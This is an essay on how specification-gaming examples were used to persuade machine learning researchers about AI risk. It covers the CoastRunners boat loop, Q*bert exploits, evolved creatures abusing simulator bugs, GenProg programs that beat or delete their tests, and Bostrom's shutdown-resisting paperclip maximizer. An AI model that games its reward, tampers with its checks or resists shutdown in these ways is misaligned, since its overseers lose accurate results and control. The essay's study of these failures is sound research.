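# Specification-gaming demonstrations as a way to persuade machine learning researchers about AI risk

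## What specification gaming is, and whom the examples were meant to persuade

Specification gaming occurs when an AI system meets the literal objective someone gave it but doesn't do what that person wanted. For instance, a program that earns points in a boat-racing game may circle forever, hitting the same targets, instead of finishing the race. From 2016 on, people who worried that advanced AI might become dangerous collected such cases in short clips and long lists. They showed them to researchers in machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from data or experience. Many of those researchers had found the standard arguments for worry speculative, and examples of real systems doing something plainly wrong seemed more likely to persuade them.

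An *agent* is a program or robot that takes actions in an environment, such as a robot vacuum cleaner choosing where to drive next. *Reinforcement learning* trains an agent by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. The glossary in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety with Dario Amodei and Seth Baum* (2016), a podcast from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks, compares this to training a dog. The *reward function* is the rule that gives the agent its score, like a parent's rule of paying a child a dollar per washed plate. An *evolutionary algorithm* instead produces many variants of a program, scores each one with a *fitness function* and breeds the next generation from the best. A farmer who breeds only from the cows that give the most milk is using liters per day as a fitness function. A *proxy objective* is a measurable stand-in for what the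 designer really wants, as an exam grade is for understanding.

Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. If a school pays teachers by exam results, the results will improve, partly because teachers will drill students for the exam.

### What counts as gaming

*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, gives the usual definition of the term as behavior that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". In one example, designers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. They rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face, measured while the arm was not touching the block. Instead of picking up the red block and placing it on the blue one, which is fairly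 hard, the arm flipped the red block upside down. This put the bottom face on top and earned the reward.

The fault was in the description of the task, not the learning algorithm, as Krakovna and colleagues make clear. The flip is a problem for someone who wants stacked blocks, but they add that someone who only wants to test learning algorithms could fairly count it as a success, since the agent found a new way to earn the reward as specified.

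Much surprising behavior is not gaming, and telling the two apart requires knowing what the designer intended. In 2016, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo surprised human experts with Move 37 of its second game against the champion Lee Sedol. The objective was to win, and the move helped AlphaGo win. Krakovna and colleagues place Move 37 and the flipped block at opposite ends of one spectrum, and they concede that there is no objective way to say where on it a welcome surprise becomes an exploit.

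An agent that is merely incompetent is not gaming its specification either. In *Back to Basics*, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) evolved agents to play Atari games. In the submarine game Seaquest, most of their runs settled on the same strategy of diving to the bottom, shooting left and right, and dying for lack of oxygen. This fails the designer, but it also scores poorly on the literal objective, which was points, so the agent got stuck on a bad strategy rather than finding a loophole.

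The harder line to draw is the one between gaming a reward and tampering with it. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, start from the difference between the *intended* reward, which would encourage the task the designer has in mind, and the *observed* reward, which is the number that actually reaches the agent. Their running example is a small grid world in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds around, with this reward at each time step $t$:

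$$R_t = \#\text{diamonds in goal area} - \#\text{rocks in goal area}$$

Suppose a careless designer had written "number of objects in the goal area" instead. An agent that hauls in rocks would be gaming the reward, because it would be exploiting a rule that was wrong as written. If the designer wrote the right rule, but the agent could reach the computer that stores it and edited the formula so that rocks count as diamonds, that would be reward tampering. Everitt and colleagues write the reward as $R(S_t; \Theta_t)$, where $S_t$ is the state of the world and $\Theta_t$ stands for the reward function in force at the time. $\Theta_*$ stands for the one the designer intended. In gaming, $\Theta_t$ differs from $\Theta_*$ because the designer made a mistake, and the agent doesn't change it. In tampering, the agent's actions change $\Theta_t$ or corrupt the information about $S_t$ that the function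 receives. Their clearest real case is of rats with an electrode in the brain's pleasure center, which pressed the button that delivered the current until they forgot to eat and sleep. Everitt and colleagues wrote that reinforcement learning agents of the time mostly lacked the capability for serious tampering.

Victoria Krakovna, who was first author on DeepMind's 2020 definition and maintains the best-known list of examples, drew this distinction more loosely in 2019. In her version, gaming exploits a badly designed score, while tampering exploits one that was badly implemented or left where the agent could affect it. The racing boat was an example of gaming. Her example of tampering was an agent that plays Q*bert, an arcade game in which a character hops around a pyramid of cubes and changes their color to clear the level.

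The Q*bert agent came from the same Freiburg experiments as the Seaquest one and was evolved, not trained by reinforcement learning. Chrabaszcz and colleagues took a neural network with about 1.7 million adjustable numbers, made 798 copies with random noise added, let each copy play one game, and set the next network to a weighted average of the 50 that scored highest. They repeated this cycle for hours on 400 processors, with the game score as the only fitness function.

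The agent learned two odd strategies. In one, it gathers some points early on and then stops trying to finish the level. It waits until an enemy is right beside it and jumps off the pyramid. The enemy follows and dies, which earns enough points to win back the lost life, and the agent repeats the trick. In the other, the agent finishes the first level and then hops about, seemingly at random. The game does not move on to the second level. Instead, the platforms blink and the score climbs to nearly 1 million before the episode runs out of time. Later retellings give the figure as "millions". Chrabaszcz and colleagues did not know why this happens, and the trick was unreliable. With slightly different starting conditions, 22 of 30 test games ended in a low score. The best of their three Q*bert training runs averaged 263,242 points with a standard deviation of 433,050, about what one would expect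 if a quarter of the games reached the very high score and the rest scored far lower.

Under Krakovna's 2019 distinction, the suicide loop is gaming, because the game's makers chose to reward a kill that highly, and the blinking platforms are tampering, because nobody chose to reward them at all. The second classification is less certain. The agent did not rewrite its reward function, and nobody worked out what the bug does inside the game, so it is hard to say whether the case meets the stricter definition of tampering that Everitt and colleagues use. Krakovna also said at the time that there were no real examples yet of an agent gaining control of the channel that delivers its reward, and regarded that as different in kind from exploiting a bug. DeepMind's 2020 definition is broad enough to cover both Q*bert strategies, and the post includes exploits of simulator bugs under specification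 gaming. That broad sense is the most useful for following the argument about persuasion, because the people who circulated these examples rarely sorted them by type.

### The abstract case, and what researchers said about it

Before 2016, anyone who wanted to convince a machine learning researcher that AI might be catastrophically dangerous had to argue mostly from first principles. The central text was *Superintelligence* (2014), by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) had already set out its core, which consists of two theses. The orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, so a very capable machine need not have sensible aims. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that sufficiently intelligent agents with a wide range of final goals will pursue similar intermediate ones.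 The standard illustration is the paperclip maximizer, which Bostrom introduced in 2003. A powerful AI told to make as many paperclips as possible has reason to acquire all the resources it can, because more resources mean more paperclips, and to stop people from switching it off, because it can't make paperclips while it is off. A completely different goal could lead to the same first step. As Wikipedia's *Instrumental convergence* recounts, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky suggested that a machine set to work on the Riemann hypothesis, an unproven conjecture in mathematics, might take over the Earth's resources to build supercomputers.

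Few people were working on AI risk in 2015. *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015), by the charity evaluator GiveWell, put the annual budgets of two of the main groups, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute, at about $1 million each. Elon Musk had just given $10 million to the Future of Life Institute to pass on to researchers.

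Well-known people in AI were mostly unimpressed, and for different reasons.

Some researchers thought the danger was too remote. Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, said in KDnuggets' *Part 2 of the Interview with Yann LeCun* (2014) that progress which feels exponential may be the early part of an S-shaped curve, and that futurists seemed to leave friction out of their forecasts. Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, made a well-known remark at a conference in March 2016: "Worrying about killer robots today is like worrying about overpopulation on Mars" (Higginbotham, 2016, *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*). Ng didn't object to committees on the subject but did not want to sit on one. Splinter's *The case against killer robots* quotes a fuller version of Ng's view from early 2015. Ng allowed that some AI might "turn evil" in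 hundreds or thousands of years, and then said, "I don't know how to productively work on that." Even someone who thought the risk was real could object that there was nothing productive to do about it.

Others thought the argument assumed, without saying so, that a machine would have motives. The roboticist Rodney Brooks wrote in Robohub's *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (2014) that deep learning does nothing to give a machine "intent" or overarching goals. He thought the Roomba vacuum cleaner, built by his former company, was perhaps the most purposeful robot at the time, and said it did not know that humans exist. He called worry about deliberately evil AI "pure fear mongering". A month later Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, said that the dystopian view "equates intelligence with autonomy". In extracts in the University of Washington's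 *It's Time to Intelligently Discuss Artificial Intelligence* (2014), Etzioni compares an AI that pursues its own purposes to a calculator that starts making its own calculations.

LeCun added a third objection in a half-joking Facebook post in February 2016, which Muehlhauser (2016) quotes in *Reply to LeCun on AI safety*. LeCun wrote that a machine takeover would need "many stupid engineering mistakes and ridiculously bad design", like a car with a 1,000-horsepower engine, no off switch and no brakes. It would also need an AI that someone had built to be malevolent. Luke Muehlhauser, a former director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, answered that nobody he knew of was worried about malevolence. They were worried about side effects of ordinary goals, a concern he explained using an argument from the AI researcher Stuart Russell. A system that optimizes a function of $n$ variables,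 when the objective depends on only $k<n$ of them, will often push the remaining variables to extreme values. If people care about one of those variables, the result may be terrible.

Part of the audience already accepted the abstract idea of specification gaming. Thomas Dietterich, then president of the field's main professional association, and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research listed it among five near-term risks in *Rise of Concerns About AI* in October 2015. They called it the "Sorcerer's Apprentice" problem and gave the example of a self-driving car that is told to reach the airport as quickly as possible and might drive at 125 miles per hour. They also remarked that many of the stories about out-of-control superintelligence are variations on this theme. They wanted their colleagues to concentrate on the near-term risks, but they also asked for study of the long-term ones, even if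 researchers judged those to be very small and far off. Both sides therefore agreed that a machine can follow a bad instruction too literally, and disagreed about whether that ordinary engineering nuisance becomes catastrophic as machines improve.

The mood had not changed much by the summer of 2016. Ariel Conn of the Future of Life Institute, who watched all four of that year's White House symposia on AI, described researchers repeatedly insisting that talks keep to short-term issues (Conn 2016, *Transcript*). But when the same researchers described their own work, they brought up control, transparency and bias. Surveys that researchers have run since are a better guide to ordinary opinion in the field, because Conn was not a neutral observer and a handful of quotable critics is not a representative sample.

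Still, researchers in the field who cared about safety had reached a similar diagnosis. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) recast the subject as accidents in machine learning systems. Olah announced the paper in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, which called most earlier discussion "very hypothetical and speculative". Dario Amodei, the paper's lead author, said on Conn's podcast that Bostrom's work was thought-provoking, but that researchers should for now stick to scenarios like the systems people had already built. Amodei thought the doubts of people like Etzioni came largely from "a kind of vagueness" about how one would work on the problem, and reported that Etzioni had welcomed the new paper. This is an author's account of persuading at most one skeptic, and the paper Etzioni welcomed was a research agenda.

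A recorded case of specification gaming is a much better answer to some of these objections than to others. Brooks and Etzioni held that a machine needs intentions of its own before it can work against its makers, but the Q*bert agent did so without any. LeCun held that disaster would require many stupid mistakes, but the Lego reward was a single small mistake of a kind that competent people often make. Ng saw nothing to work on, but a failure that anyone can reproduce gives researchers a problem to study. An exploit in an arcade game is almost no evidence about timing, however, and it doesn't show, without further argument, that anyone would get hurt.

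That leaves open whether concrete failures convinced machine learning researchers where abstract arguments had not, and whether the circling boat and hopping cartoon character trivialized the problem they were meant to illustrate, because they were funny and seemed easy to fix.

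## The boat race clip and the plan behind it

The boat that circles a lagoon for points is probably the best-known case of specification gaming. OpenAI published the example in December 2016, six months after *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, and Dario Amodei was an author of both. In the paper, he and his co-authors tried to turn worries about AI into problems that machine learning researchers could study on the systems they already had. The boat was a real example of the kind of problem that the paper had illustrated mostly with imaginary ones.

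### Restating the worry as research problems

Amodei gave the fullest account of his motives in *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world* (Wiblin, 2017), a podcast interview from the careers organization 80,000 Hours. He had been unhappy with both sides. People who worried about AI risk talked very abstractly about what an agent with some utility function (a numerical ranking of outcomes) would have an incentive to do. Amodei thought this relied on a lot of unstated assumptions and gave people little they could act on. Machine learning researchers largely thought that AI safety was about machines malevolently rising up against their creators, and even those who knew better were afraid that talking about safety would feed that fear.

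Amodei's solution was to look for problems that have a mild form today and a severe form later. A Google photo-captioning system that had learned mostly from pictures of white people labeled a Black user as a gorilla. An artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI about as capable as people at all kinds of tasks, might similarly learn in a simulation and then break things in the real world because the new situation differs from the old one. Amodei told Wiblin that linking the current and future problems was the "explicit strategy". Nobody can run experiments on an AGI that doesn't exist, so in his view researchers should find something conceptually similar to test now and update their methods as systems become more powerful.

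Amodei and colleagues define an accident as unintended and harmful behavior caused by poor design, and they sort accidents by where the design went wrong. They illustrate each of their five problems with a fictional office-cleaning robot.

| Problem | What goes wrong | The cleaning robot's version |
|---|---|---|
| Negative side effects | The objective covers the task and ignores everything else | It knocks over a vase because that way is faster |
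| Reward hacking | The objective has an easy solution that defeats its purpose | It earns reward for seeing no mess, so it switches off its vision |
| Scalable oversight | Checking the true objective is too expensive to do often | It can't ask about every object before throwing it out |
| Safe exploration | The objective is right, but trial and error is dangerous | It tries putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet |
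| Distributional shift | The objective is right, but the surroundings have changed | It cleans an office the way it learned to clean a factory |

For each problem, "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" also proposes experiments that a graduate student could start on. For side effects, it suggests a toy world in which an agent has to move a block past a lot of vases. The vases would stand in different places each time, to test whether the agent learns to avoid them without being told to. For reward hacking, it suggests more natural versions of the "delusion box", in which an agent can distort its own perception so that it appears to be earning a high reward.

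Bostrom's superintelligent agents come up only briefly in the introduction, where Amodei and colleagues write that such extreme scenarios can lead to "unnecessarily speculative discussions that lack precision" and cite critics who had made this complaint. This was a smaller concession to the critics than it seems. Two months later, Amodei said on the Future of Life Institute's podcast that Bostrom's scenarios are roughly what happens when a system more powerful than humans has one of the problems described in the paper. He called his disagreement with the people who worried about such scenarios "more tactical". He wanted problems that let a researcher make a guess, test it, learn that it was half wrong and try again.

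Jeff Kaufman, a programmer who was looking into superintelligence risk, recorded another part of the reasoning in his notes, *Conversation with Dario Amodei* (2017). Amodei divided intelligence into predicting the environment, acting on the predictions, and having complex goals. Researchers had worked mostly on prediction and action, since the goal in handwriting recognition or Go is simple to write down. He thought much of the danger lay in this imbalance, because if AGI arrived while people were still new to specifying complicated goals, they might get those goals wrong.

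Amodei also told Kaufman that safety research should be worth doing as ordinary machine learning, even for someone who doesn't care about the long term. Kaufman asked why anyone then needed to do it for altruistic reasons, since companies also want systems that do what they're told. Amodei answered that the work has some benefit in the short run but more in the long run, so companies will do too little of it.

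The drawback of this plan is that a researcher can work on the problem without accepting the worry behind it. Amodei saw this happen at OpenAI. He told Wiblin that his follow-up work on learning from human preferences finally showed some colleagues what safety research could be, while others said it was just machine learning and didn't see what it had to do with AGI. This didn't bother him much, since at worst he had done some useful machine learning. Seth Baum, who interviewed him for the Future of Life Institute, suggested that the bigger obstacle might be researchers who agree politely and then ignore the subject. Amodei had met that attitude too, and didn't mind it as long as enough other people were working on the problems.

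On this evidence, I expect the plan was better at recruiting researchers than at changing their minds about catastrophe, because it required them to agree to so little.

### What the boat did

Amodei joined OpenAI, then a small nonprofit laboratory, in the summer of 2016. OpenAI was building Universe, a software platform that let agents play thousands of small browser games by looking at the pixels on the screen. Amodei saw it as a place to study safety. Researchers could, for instance, train an agent on one racing game, move it to another and watch how it misbehaved.

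One of the games was CoastRunners, a boat race that Amodei and his colleague Jack Clark discussed in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). People who play CoastRunners generally try to finish quickly and ahead of the other boats. The game gives points for hitting targets along the route, however, and not for progress around the course. The researchers assumed that the score would reflect how well a player was racing, and they included the game in an internal benchmark for reinforcement learning systems on racing games.

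The agent found an isolated lagoon with three targets that reappear some time after a boat knocks them over. It learned to turn in a large circle, timed to hit each target just as the target reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way on the track. It still scored higher than is possible by completing the course normally, and on average 20 percent higher than human players.

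That last figure compares an agent that was only collecting points with human players who were presumably trying to win the race, at least most of the time, so it doesn't show that the agent drove better. Clark and Amodei also didn't name the learning algorithm or report how many agents they had trained, so their post doesn't show how often training produces this behavior. But one case is enough to support their point that an agent can score highly without doing well in the race.

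When Amodei retold the story to Wiblin, he added that the targets also give the boat a burst of speed, so each circle makes the next one faster. He said that in one sense nobody should be surprised, because looping earns the most points. He found it instructive that the behavior was so hard to predict. A person can read a reward function, think they know what it means, and get something very different, and a small change in the reward can produce a large change in behavior.

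Clark and Amodei wrote in the OpenAI post that people rely on proxies like this score because it is often infeasible to write down exactly what they want. These proxies often work well, but they sometimes lead to undesired or even dangerous actions. Clark and Amodei suggested several remedies, including learning from human feedback, and warned that these might have shortcomings of their own.

### Why a loop can pay

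Suppose, for illustration, that each attempt lasts two minutes and each target is worth 100 points. A boat that races properly hits 30 targets and crosses the line just as time runs out. A boat circling in the lagoon takes ten seconds per lap and hits three targets each time.

$$\text{finishing} = 30 \times 100 = 3{,}000$$

$$\text{looping} = 12 \times 3 \times 100 = 3{,}600$$

Looping wins by 20 percent, a margin chosen to match OpenAI's figure. With a 500-point bonus for finishing, looping would still win by 3,600 points to 3,500. A 1,000-point bonus would make finishing score higher, but if the attempt were extended to four minutes, looping would win again, by 7,200 points to 4,000.

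Researchers had seen this kind of loop well before 2016 in work on *reward shaping*, which means giving an agent extra rewards on the way to a goal. A lecture at Brown University (2024) explains shaping with a dog learning to fetch slippers. The owner first rewards it for going into the closet, then for picking up the slippers as well, and finally for bringing them. The lecture also describes how shaping can fail when a designer wants an agent to ride a bicycle to a distant goal and adds a reward for staying balanced. The agent may learn to ride in circles, since this keeps earning the balancing reward and avoids a risky turn toward the goal.

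Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which extra rewards are safe to add. (This is the same Andrew Ng who later dismissed worries about killer robots.) The designer gives every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential. In a race, the potential could be the distance covered so far. When the agent moves from state $s$ to state $s'$, it receives an extra reward, which the lecture notes *Inverse RL* write as:

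$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Here $\gamma$ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. If $\gamma = 1$, the extra reward is just the change in potential. The boat gains by moving forward and loses the same amount by moving back, as a hiker who returns to the starting point has gone down exactly as far as up. For a loop that passes through states $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_n$ and ends where it began, so that $s_n = s_0$, the extra rewards add up to nothing:

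$$\sum_{t=0}^{n-1}\big[\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big] = \Phi(s_n)-\Phi(s_0) = 0$$

With discounting, the reward at step $t$ counts for $\gamma^t$ times its face value. The terms in the middle still cancel, and what remains is:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{n-1}\gamma^t\big[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big] = \gamma^n\,\Phi(s_n)-\Phi(s_0)$$

With invented numbers again, let $\gamma = 0.99$ and suppose the boat circles the lagoon in four steps, with potentials of 10, 12, 14, 12 and 10. The loop changes its total by $(0.99^4 - 1) \times 10$, or about $-0.39$. A boat that stayed at the starting point for four steps would lose the same amount, so circling earns nothing extra.

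As $n$ grows, $\gamma^n\Phi(s_n)$ shrinks toward zero, so every strategy gets the same shaping total, $-\Phi(s_0)$. If the race can end, the designer gets the same result by setting the potential of the final state to zero. The extra rewards may help the agent learn faster, but they can't change which strategy is best. The targets in CoastRunners work differently, because the boat gains points each time it hits one and never loses them.

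According to the notes *Reward Shaping*, Porteus described the same kind of transformation in 1975, and Ng and colleagues added a partial converse in 1999. They showed that any extra reward without this form changes the best strategy in some environment, and they traced some well-known "bugs" in shaping to such rewards.

Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) used this idea in *AI Safety Gridworlds* to explain the boat race, which they rebuilt at DeepMind as a tiny board game. An agent is supposed to sail clockwise around a track, and gets 3 points whenever it enters an arrow tile in the direction of the arrow. But it can earn as much by stepping back and forth on one arrow tile, because it gets 3 points each time it steps forward and doesn't lose those points when it steps back. A hidden score, clockwise motion minus counterclockwise motion over 100 steps, shows that the agent has made no progress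 around the track.

The researchers ran two standard learning algorithms on this game and on others with a similarly flawed reward. Both algorithms learned to collect the visible reward well but did poorly on the hidden scores. Leike and colleagues had expected this, since neither algorithm can detect that its reward is wrong. They acknowledged that the test may seem unfair, because nothing tells the agent that stepping back and forth is a worse way to earn points than going around the track. They released the code, so skeptical researchers could run the test themselves instead of relying on OpenAI's account of a boat in a browser game. *Concrete Problems* had called for something close to this.

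### Whose reward it was

DeepMind's 2020 post on specification gaming also discusses the boat but describes its reward differently. Krakovna and colleagues wrote that the agent "was given a shaping reward" for hitting green blocks along the track, which changed the best strategy from racing to going in circles. They presented the case as an example of badly designed shaping, and noted that shaping can change the best strategy if it isn't based on a potential. They didn't explain what a potential is, and a commenter on the version posted to the forum LessWrong asked for a sentence or two about it.

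In the OpenAI post, the points for targets are the game's own score. Amodei told Wiblin that the points came from the way the game was programmed and that you couldn't change them. The two accounts can be partly reconciled, because the makers of CoastRunners may well have put targets along the route to draw human players forward, which would be a kind of shaping. But the OpenAI researchers didn't add the targets as a hint for their agent.

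If the researchers had added the points themselves, the clip would show a mistake that had been in the literature, along with a solution, since 1999. A machine learning researcher could reasonably conclude that OpenAI should have read Ng's paper. But according to OpenAI, the researchers took a number that somebody else had designed for another purpose and assumed it measured what they cared about, which is a more ordinary mistake and much harder to rule out with a theorem.

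The theorem also wouldn't have fixed the boat race. Ng and colleagues assume the original reward is correct and show what a designer can add without changing which strategy is best. As Clark and Amodei describe it, CoastRunners had no reward for finishing. If the target points had followed the potential-based formula, every strategy would have had the same total, so neither circling nor finishing would have had an advantage. Someone would still have had to specify finishing as the goal, a step the researchers skipped when they adopted the game's score.

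### Where the clip went

Most of the documented retellings come from people who already worked on AI safety. Amodei told the story in July 2017 to an audience that included people considering a career in AI research. DeepMind's researchers used the boat twice, in the board game and in the 2020 post, which shows the clip.

The cleaning robot also remained in use as an example. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), a long survey, uses the robot and its wet mop to introduce safety problems.

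The boat is also incident 65 in the AI Incident Database, a public catalog of AI failures, under the title *Reinforcement Learning Reward Functions in Video Games*. The entry lists OpenAI as both the system's developer and the party it harmed. The editors classed the case as a specification failure in software only, which fits well enough. An automatic classifier wrongly added that the system was pursuing its own goals in conflict with human ones, and that the failure occurred after deployment. It occurred in a training experiment, and the agent's only goal was the score the researchers had given it.

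Brian Christian's book *The Alignment Problem* brought the paper's message to a general audience and to computer scientists. In *Brian Christian on the alignment problem*, an interview with Wiblin and Harris (2021), Christian credited *Concrete Problems* with showing that abstract worries about AI could become "shovel-ready" problems for machine learning researchers. When he began work on the book in 2016, he suspected that long-term safety and present-day concerns such as fairness were one project. About half the people he asked disagreed, but Amodei agreed. The interview also includes an older example similar to the boat, a simulated bicycle that rides in circles instead of reaching its destination. Christian had thought he was explaining computer science to outsiders, and was surprised that computer scientists were among his most enthusiastic readers.

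Clark returned to the boat in a talk at The Curve, a conference in Berkeley, and published the text as *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (Clark, 2025). He recalled that Amodei said, on first seeing the behavior, "I love this boat! It explains the safety problem." By the time of the talk, nearly nine years had passed and both men were at the AI company Anthropic. Clark misremembered the clip slightly, describing a single high-score barrel in the middle of the course instead of the three targets in the lagoon. He compared the boat to a language model rewarded for something that merely correlates with being helpful, and told the audience that there was no difference. He expected these listeners to share his view of how far AI would go, so he was hardly using the clip to win over skeptics.

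By 2025 the experiment was also being used in teaching. Broadview Press' *Case Study*, which accompanies a textbook on value alignment, describes it for students, though it wrongly calls CoastRunners an Atari game. It explains the intended goal and how the boat's behavior differed from it, then asks how the researchers might have avoided the exploit, for example by rewarding the boat for completing the race.

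## Evolved creatures that exploited their simulators

OpenAI published the boat race to make a point about safety. Researchers who breed programs by artificial evolution had encountered similar behavior for decades, and most of them treated it as a nuisance. They fixed the bug, reran the experiment and told the story informally at conferences. In 2018 some of them collected these stories in a paper, which gave people worried about AI risk real cases that nobody had staged to support their argument.

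### How the collection came about

In an evolutionary algorithm, each candidate has a *genome*, data that encodes a body, a controller or a whole program. The candidates with the best fitness scores pass on altered copies or mixtures of their genomes to the next generation. Selection depends only on the score, so a mutation that raises it in a way the researcher didn't intend spreads as readily as one that raises it in the intended way. Sims (1994) used this method in *Evolved Virtual Creatures* to breed populations of several hundred simulated animals made of blocks.

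Some experiments use no fitness function. Instead, short programs copy themselves and compete for computer time or memory, and the ones that copy themselves fastest become common.

The idea for the collection came from Charles Ofria's laboratory at Michigan State University, where Jeff Clune was a doctoral student. Clune told Software Engineering Daily (2018), a podcast for programmers, that people at lab meetings often mentioned funny things that had happened while they were setting up experiments. After Ofria told a particularly good story, a colleague, Elizabeth Ostrowski, said that somebody should write these down. About ten years later Clune did so with Joel Lehman, who also worked at Uber's AI laboratory, and Dusan Misevic, a biologist in Paris.

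Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) collected anecdotes for *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* by sending a call to the field's mailing lists. They received about 90 submissions and chose 32, which cover the work of more than 50 researchers. The people whose stories they accepted became co-authors, so the accounts are first-hand.

Clune had worried that the stories were growing with each telling, and the podcast supports his concern. He described one case as a game of connect four, although in the paper it is five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an infinite board. The host said that researchers had wanted a tall, toppling creature to learn somersaults, but nobody had that goal.

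### Falling instead of walking or jumping

Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures whose bodies were connected blocks and whose joints were turned by simple neural networks, with body and network evolving together. In an experiment on simulated land, fitness was a creature's average speed over the ground during its ten-second life. Sims hoped for legs or snakelike wriggling, but the creatures became tall and stiff and fell over, and some somersaulted as they landed to travel a bit further.

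A little arithmetic shows why this paid. Suppose a rigid tower of height $h$ meters topples without its base slipping. Its center starts above the base and ends up $h/2$ meters to the side, so its average speed over ten seconds is:

$$\bar v = \frac{h/2}{10} = \frac{h}{20}\ \text{meters per second}$$

A two-meter tower that falls over scores 0.1 meters per second, and a 20-meter tower scores 1. Every mutation that makes the creature taller raises its score immediately, whereas a leg helps little until the limb, the joint and the network controlling it all work together. Sims solved the problem by letting each creature fall down before he started rewarding movement.

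Peter Krcah, who built on this work with a different simulator, wanted creatures that jump. At first he measured the greatest height that a creature's center of gravity reached. This mostly produced creatures about 15 centimeters tall that jumped about 7 centimeters, but it also produced some tall towers that scored well by standing still. So he changed the measure. If $z_b(t)$ is the height at time $t$ of the block that started out closest to the ground, the new fitness was:

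$$\text{fitness} = \max_t\, z_b(t)$$

A tower that stood still now scored almost nothing. Yet some of the new creatures were extremely tall and seemed to jump nearly ten times as high as before. When Krcah watched them, he saw a few large blocks on top of a long thin pole. The creature kicked the foot of the pole off the ground and fell head first, which swung the foot up into the air. A two-meter pole can raise its foot roughly two meters this way without jumping.

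Krcah's new formula ruled out the trick he had seen but still allowed one he hadn't anticipated. Lehman and colleagues don't report a third formula. They advise researchers to check regularly what their simulated solutions are doing, because in this case the numbers alone looked like a great success.

### Errors in the simulated physics

Falling over is physically realistic, but other creatures relied on errors in the simulator. Sims's simulator at first used a simple method of calculating motion that became inaccurate when things moved fast. Some of his swimmers twitched small body parts so quickly that the errors added up and pushed them through the water at impossible speeds. Some of his jumpers knocked two of their own corners together, which triggered an error that threw them into the air.

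Nick Cheney and his colleagues encountered a subtler version of this with soft robots built out of small cells. A simulator calculates motion in time steps, and shorter steps are more accurate but take more computing. To save computing time, this simulator estimated how short the steps had to be from the number of cells in the robot, so robots with fewer cells got longer steps.

The robots evolved to have only a few cells. The simulator's time steps were so long that the lowest cells could sink into the ground before it detected a collision. The simulator then pushed them out with an upward force, which gave the robots energy they had not generated. The robots vibrated and drifted quickly across the floor.

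For illustration, suppose that a cell moves down at speed $v$, that each step lasts $\Delta t$, and that the ground pushes back like a spring of stiffness $k$. The cell can sink by up to $d = v\,\Delta t$ between two checks, and the energy it gets back is:

$$E = \tfrac{1}{2}k d^2 = \tfrac{1}{2}k v^2 (\Delta t)^2$$

A step ten times as long can therefore add a hundred times as much energy. Cheney's team increased the damping where cells touch the ground, raised the minimum size of a robot and changed the formula for the length of a step.

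In 1997, Robert Feldt wanted to evolve a program, rather than a creature, to brake a plane as it lands on an aircraft carrier. The plane hooks a cable attached to two drums, and the program sets the pressure on the drums. A good program stops the plane while putting little stress on the aircraft, the hook, the cable and the pilot. Feldt expected evolving one to take many generations, but nearly perfect programs appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers.

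Feldt could find nothing wrong with the evolutionary algorithm, so he suspected the simulator. The programs were producing a force too large for the computer to store, and the number rolled over to zero, like a car's odometer after 99,999. The simulator then recorded no force and gave a perfect score to a landing that would have torn the plane apart. The paper calls this a floating-point overflow, but floating-point numbers normally overflow to infinity, so the account probably leaves out a step. Lehman and colleagues don't describe a patch here either. They report that the accident led Feldt to use evolution to search software for bugs, and that others later counted this among the early work of a subfield of software engineering.

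### Programs that beat their tests

GenProg is an evolutionary algorithm that repairs faulty software. A programmer writes a set of tests, and GenProg mutates the faulty program and keeps the versions that pass the most. When MIT's Lincoln Laboratory tried it on a program that sometimes failed to sort numbers, the tests checked whether the output $x_1, \dots, x_n$ was in order:

$$x_i \le x_{i+1} \quad \text{for every } i < n$$

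GenProg produced a program that always returned an empty list. An empty list has no numbers out of order, so it passed tests that checked only the order of the output. The tests also needed to check that the output contained the same numbers as the input, a requirement a human programmer would take for granted. In another project, the researchers limited how much processor time a program could use, and GenProg produced programs that slept forever and used none.

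A third experiment scored programs by how closely their output matched the correct answer, which the researchers had stored in text files. After several generations, many programs suddenly had perfect scores, although their code was clearly still broken. One of them had deleted the answer files. The scoring code gave full marks when it found no answer file, so every program in the population got them.

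The program destroyed information that the scoring depended on, which is closer to reward tampering, as Everitt and colleagues define it, than anything the Q\*bert agent did. The researchers had published the case by 2010, nine years before Krakovna said there were no real examples of an agent gaining control of the channel that delivers its reward. It is a weak counterexample, though, because the deletion came from a chance edit and helped every competitor equally, so the program that did it gained no advantage. In all three projects, the researchers eventually fixed the problem by rewriting the fitness function or forbidding certain behavior.

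Ofria's experiment, which prompted the collection, went through more rounds of fixes. He was studying how digital organisms cope with a high mutation rate. The organisms were self-copying programs in a software world called Avida, where programs gain speed by doing small tasks with numbers, and faster programs make more copies. Ofria wanted to observe robustness to harmful mutations without interference from helpful ones. So whenever an organism mutated, Avida paused, measured how fast the mutant copied itself in a separate test environment, and deleted it if it was faster than its parent.

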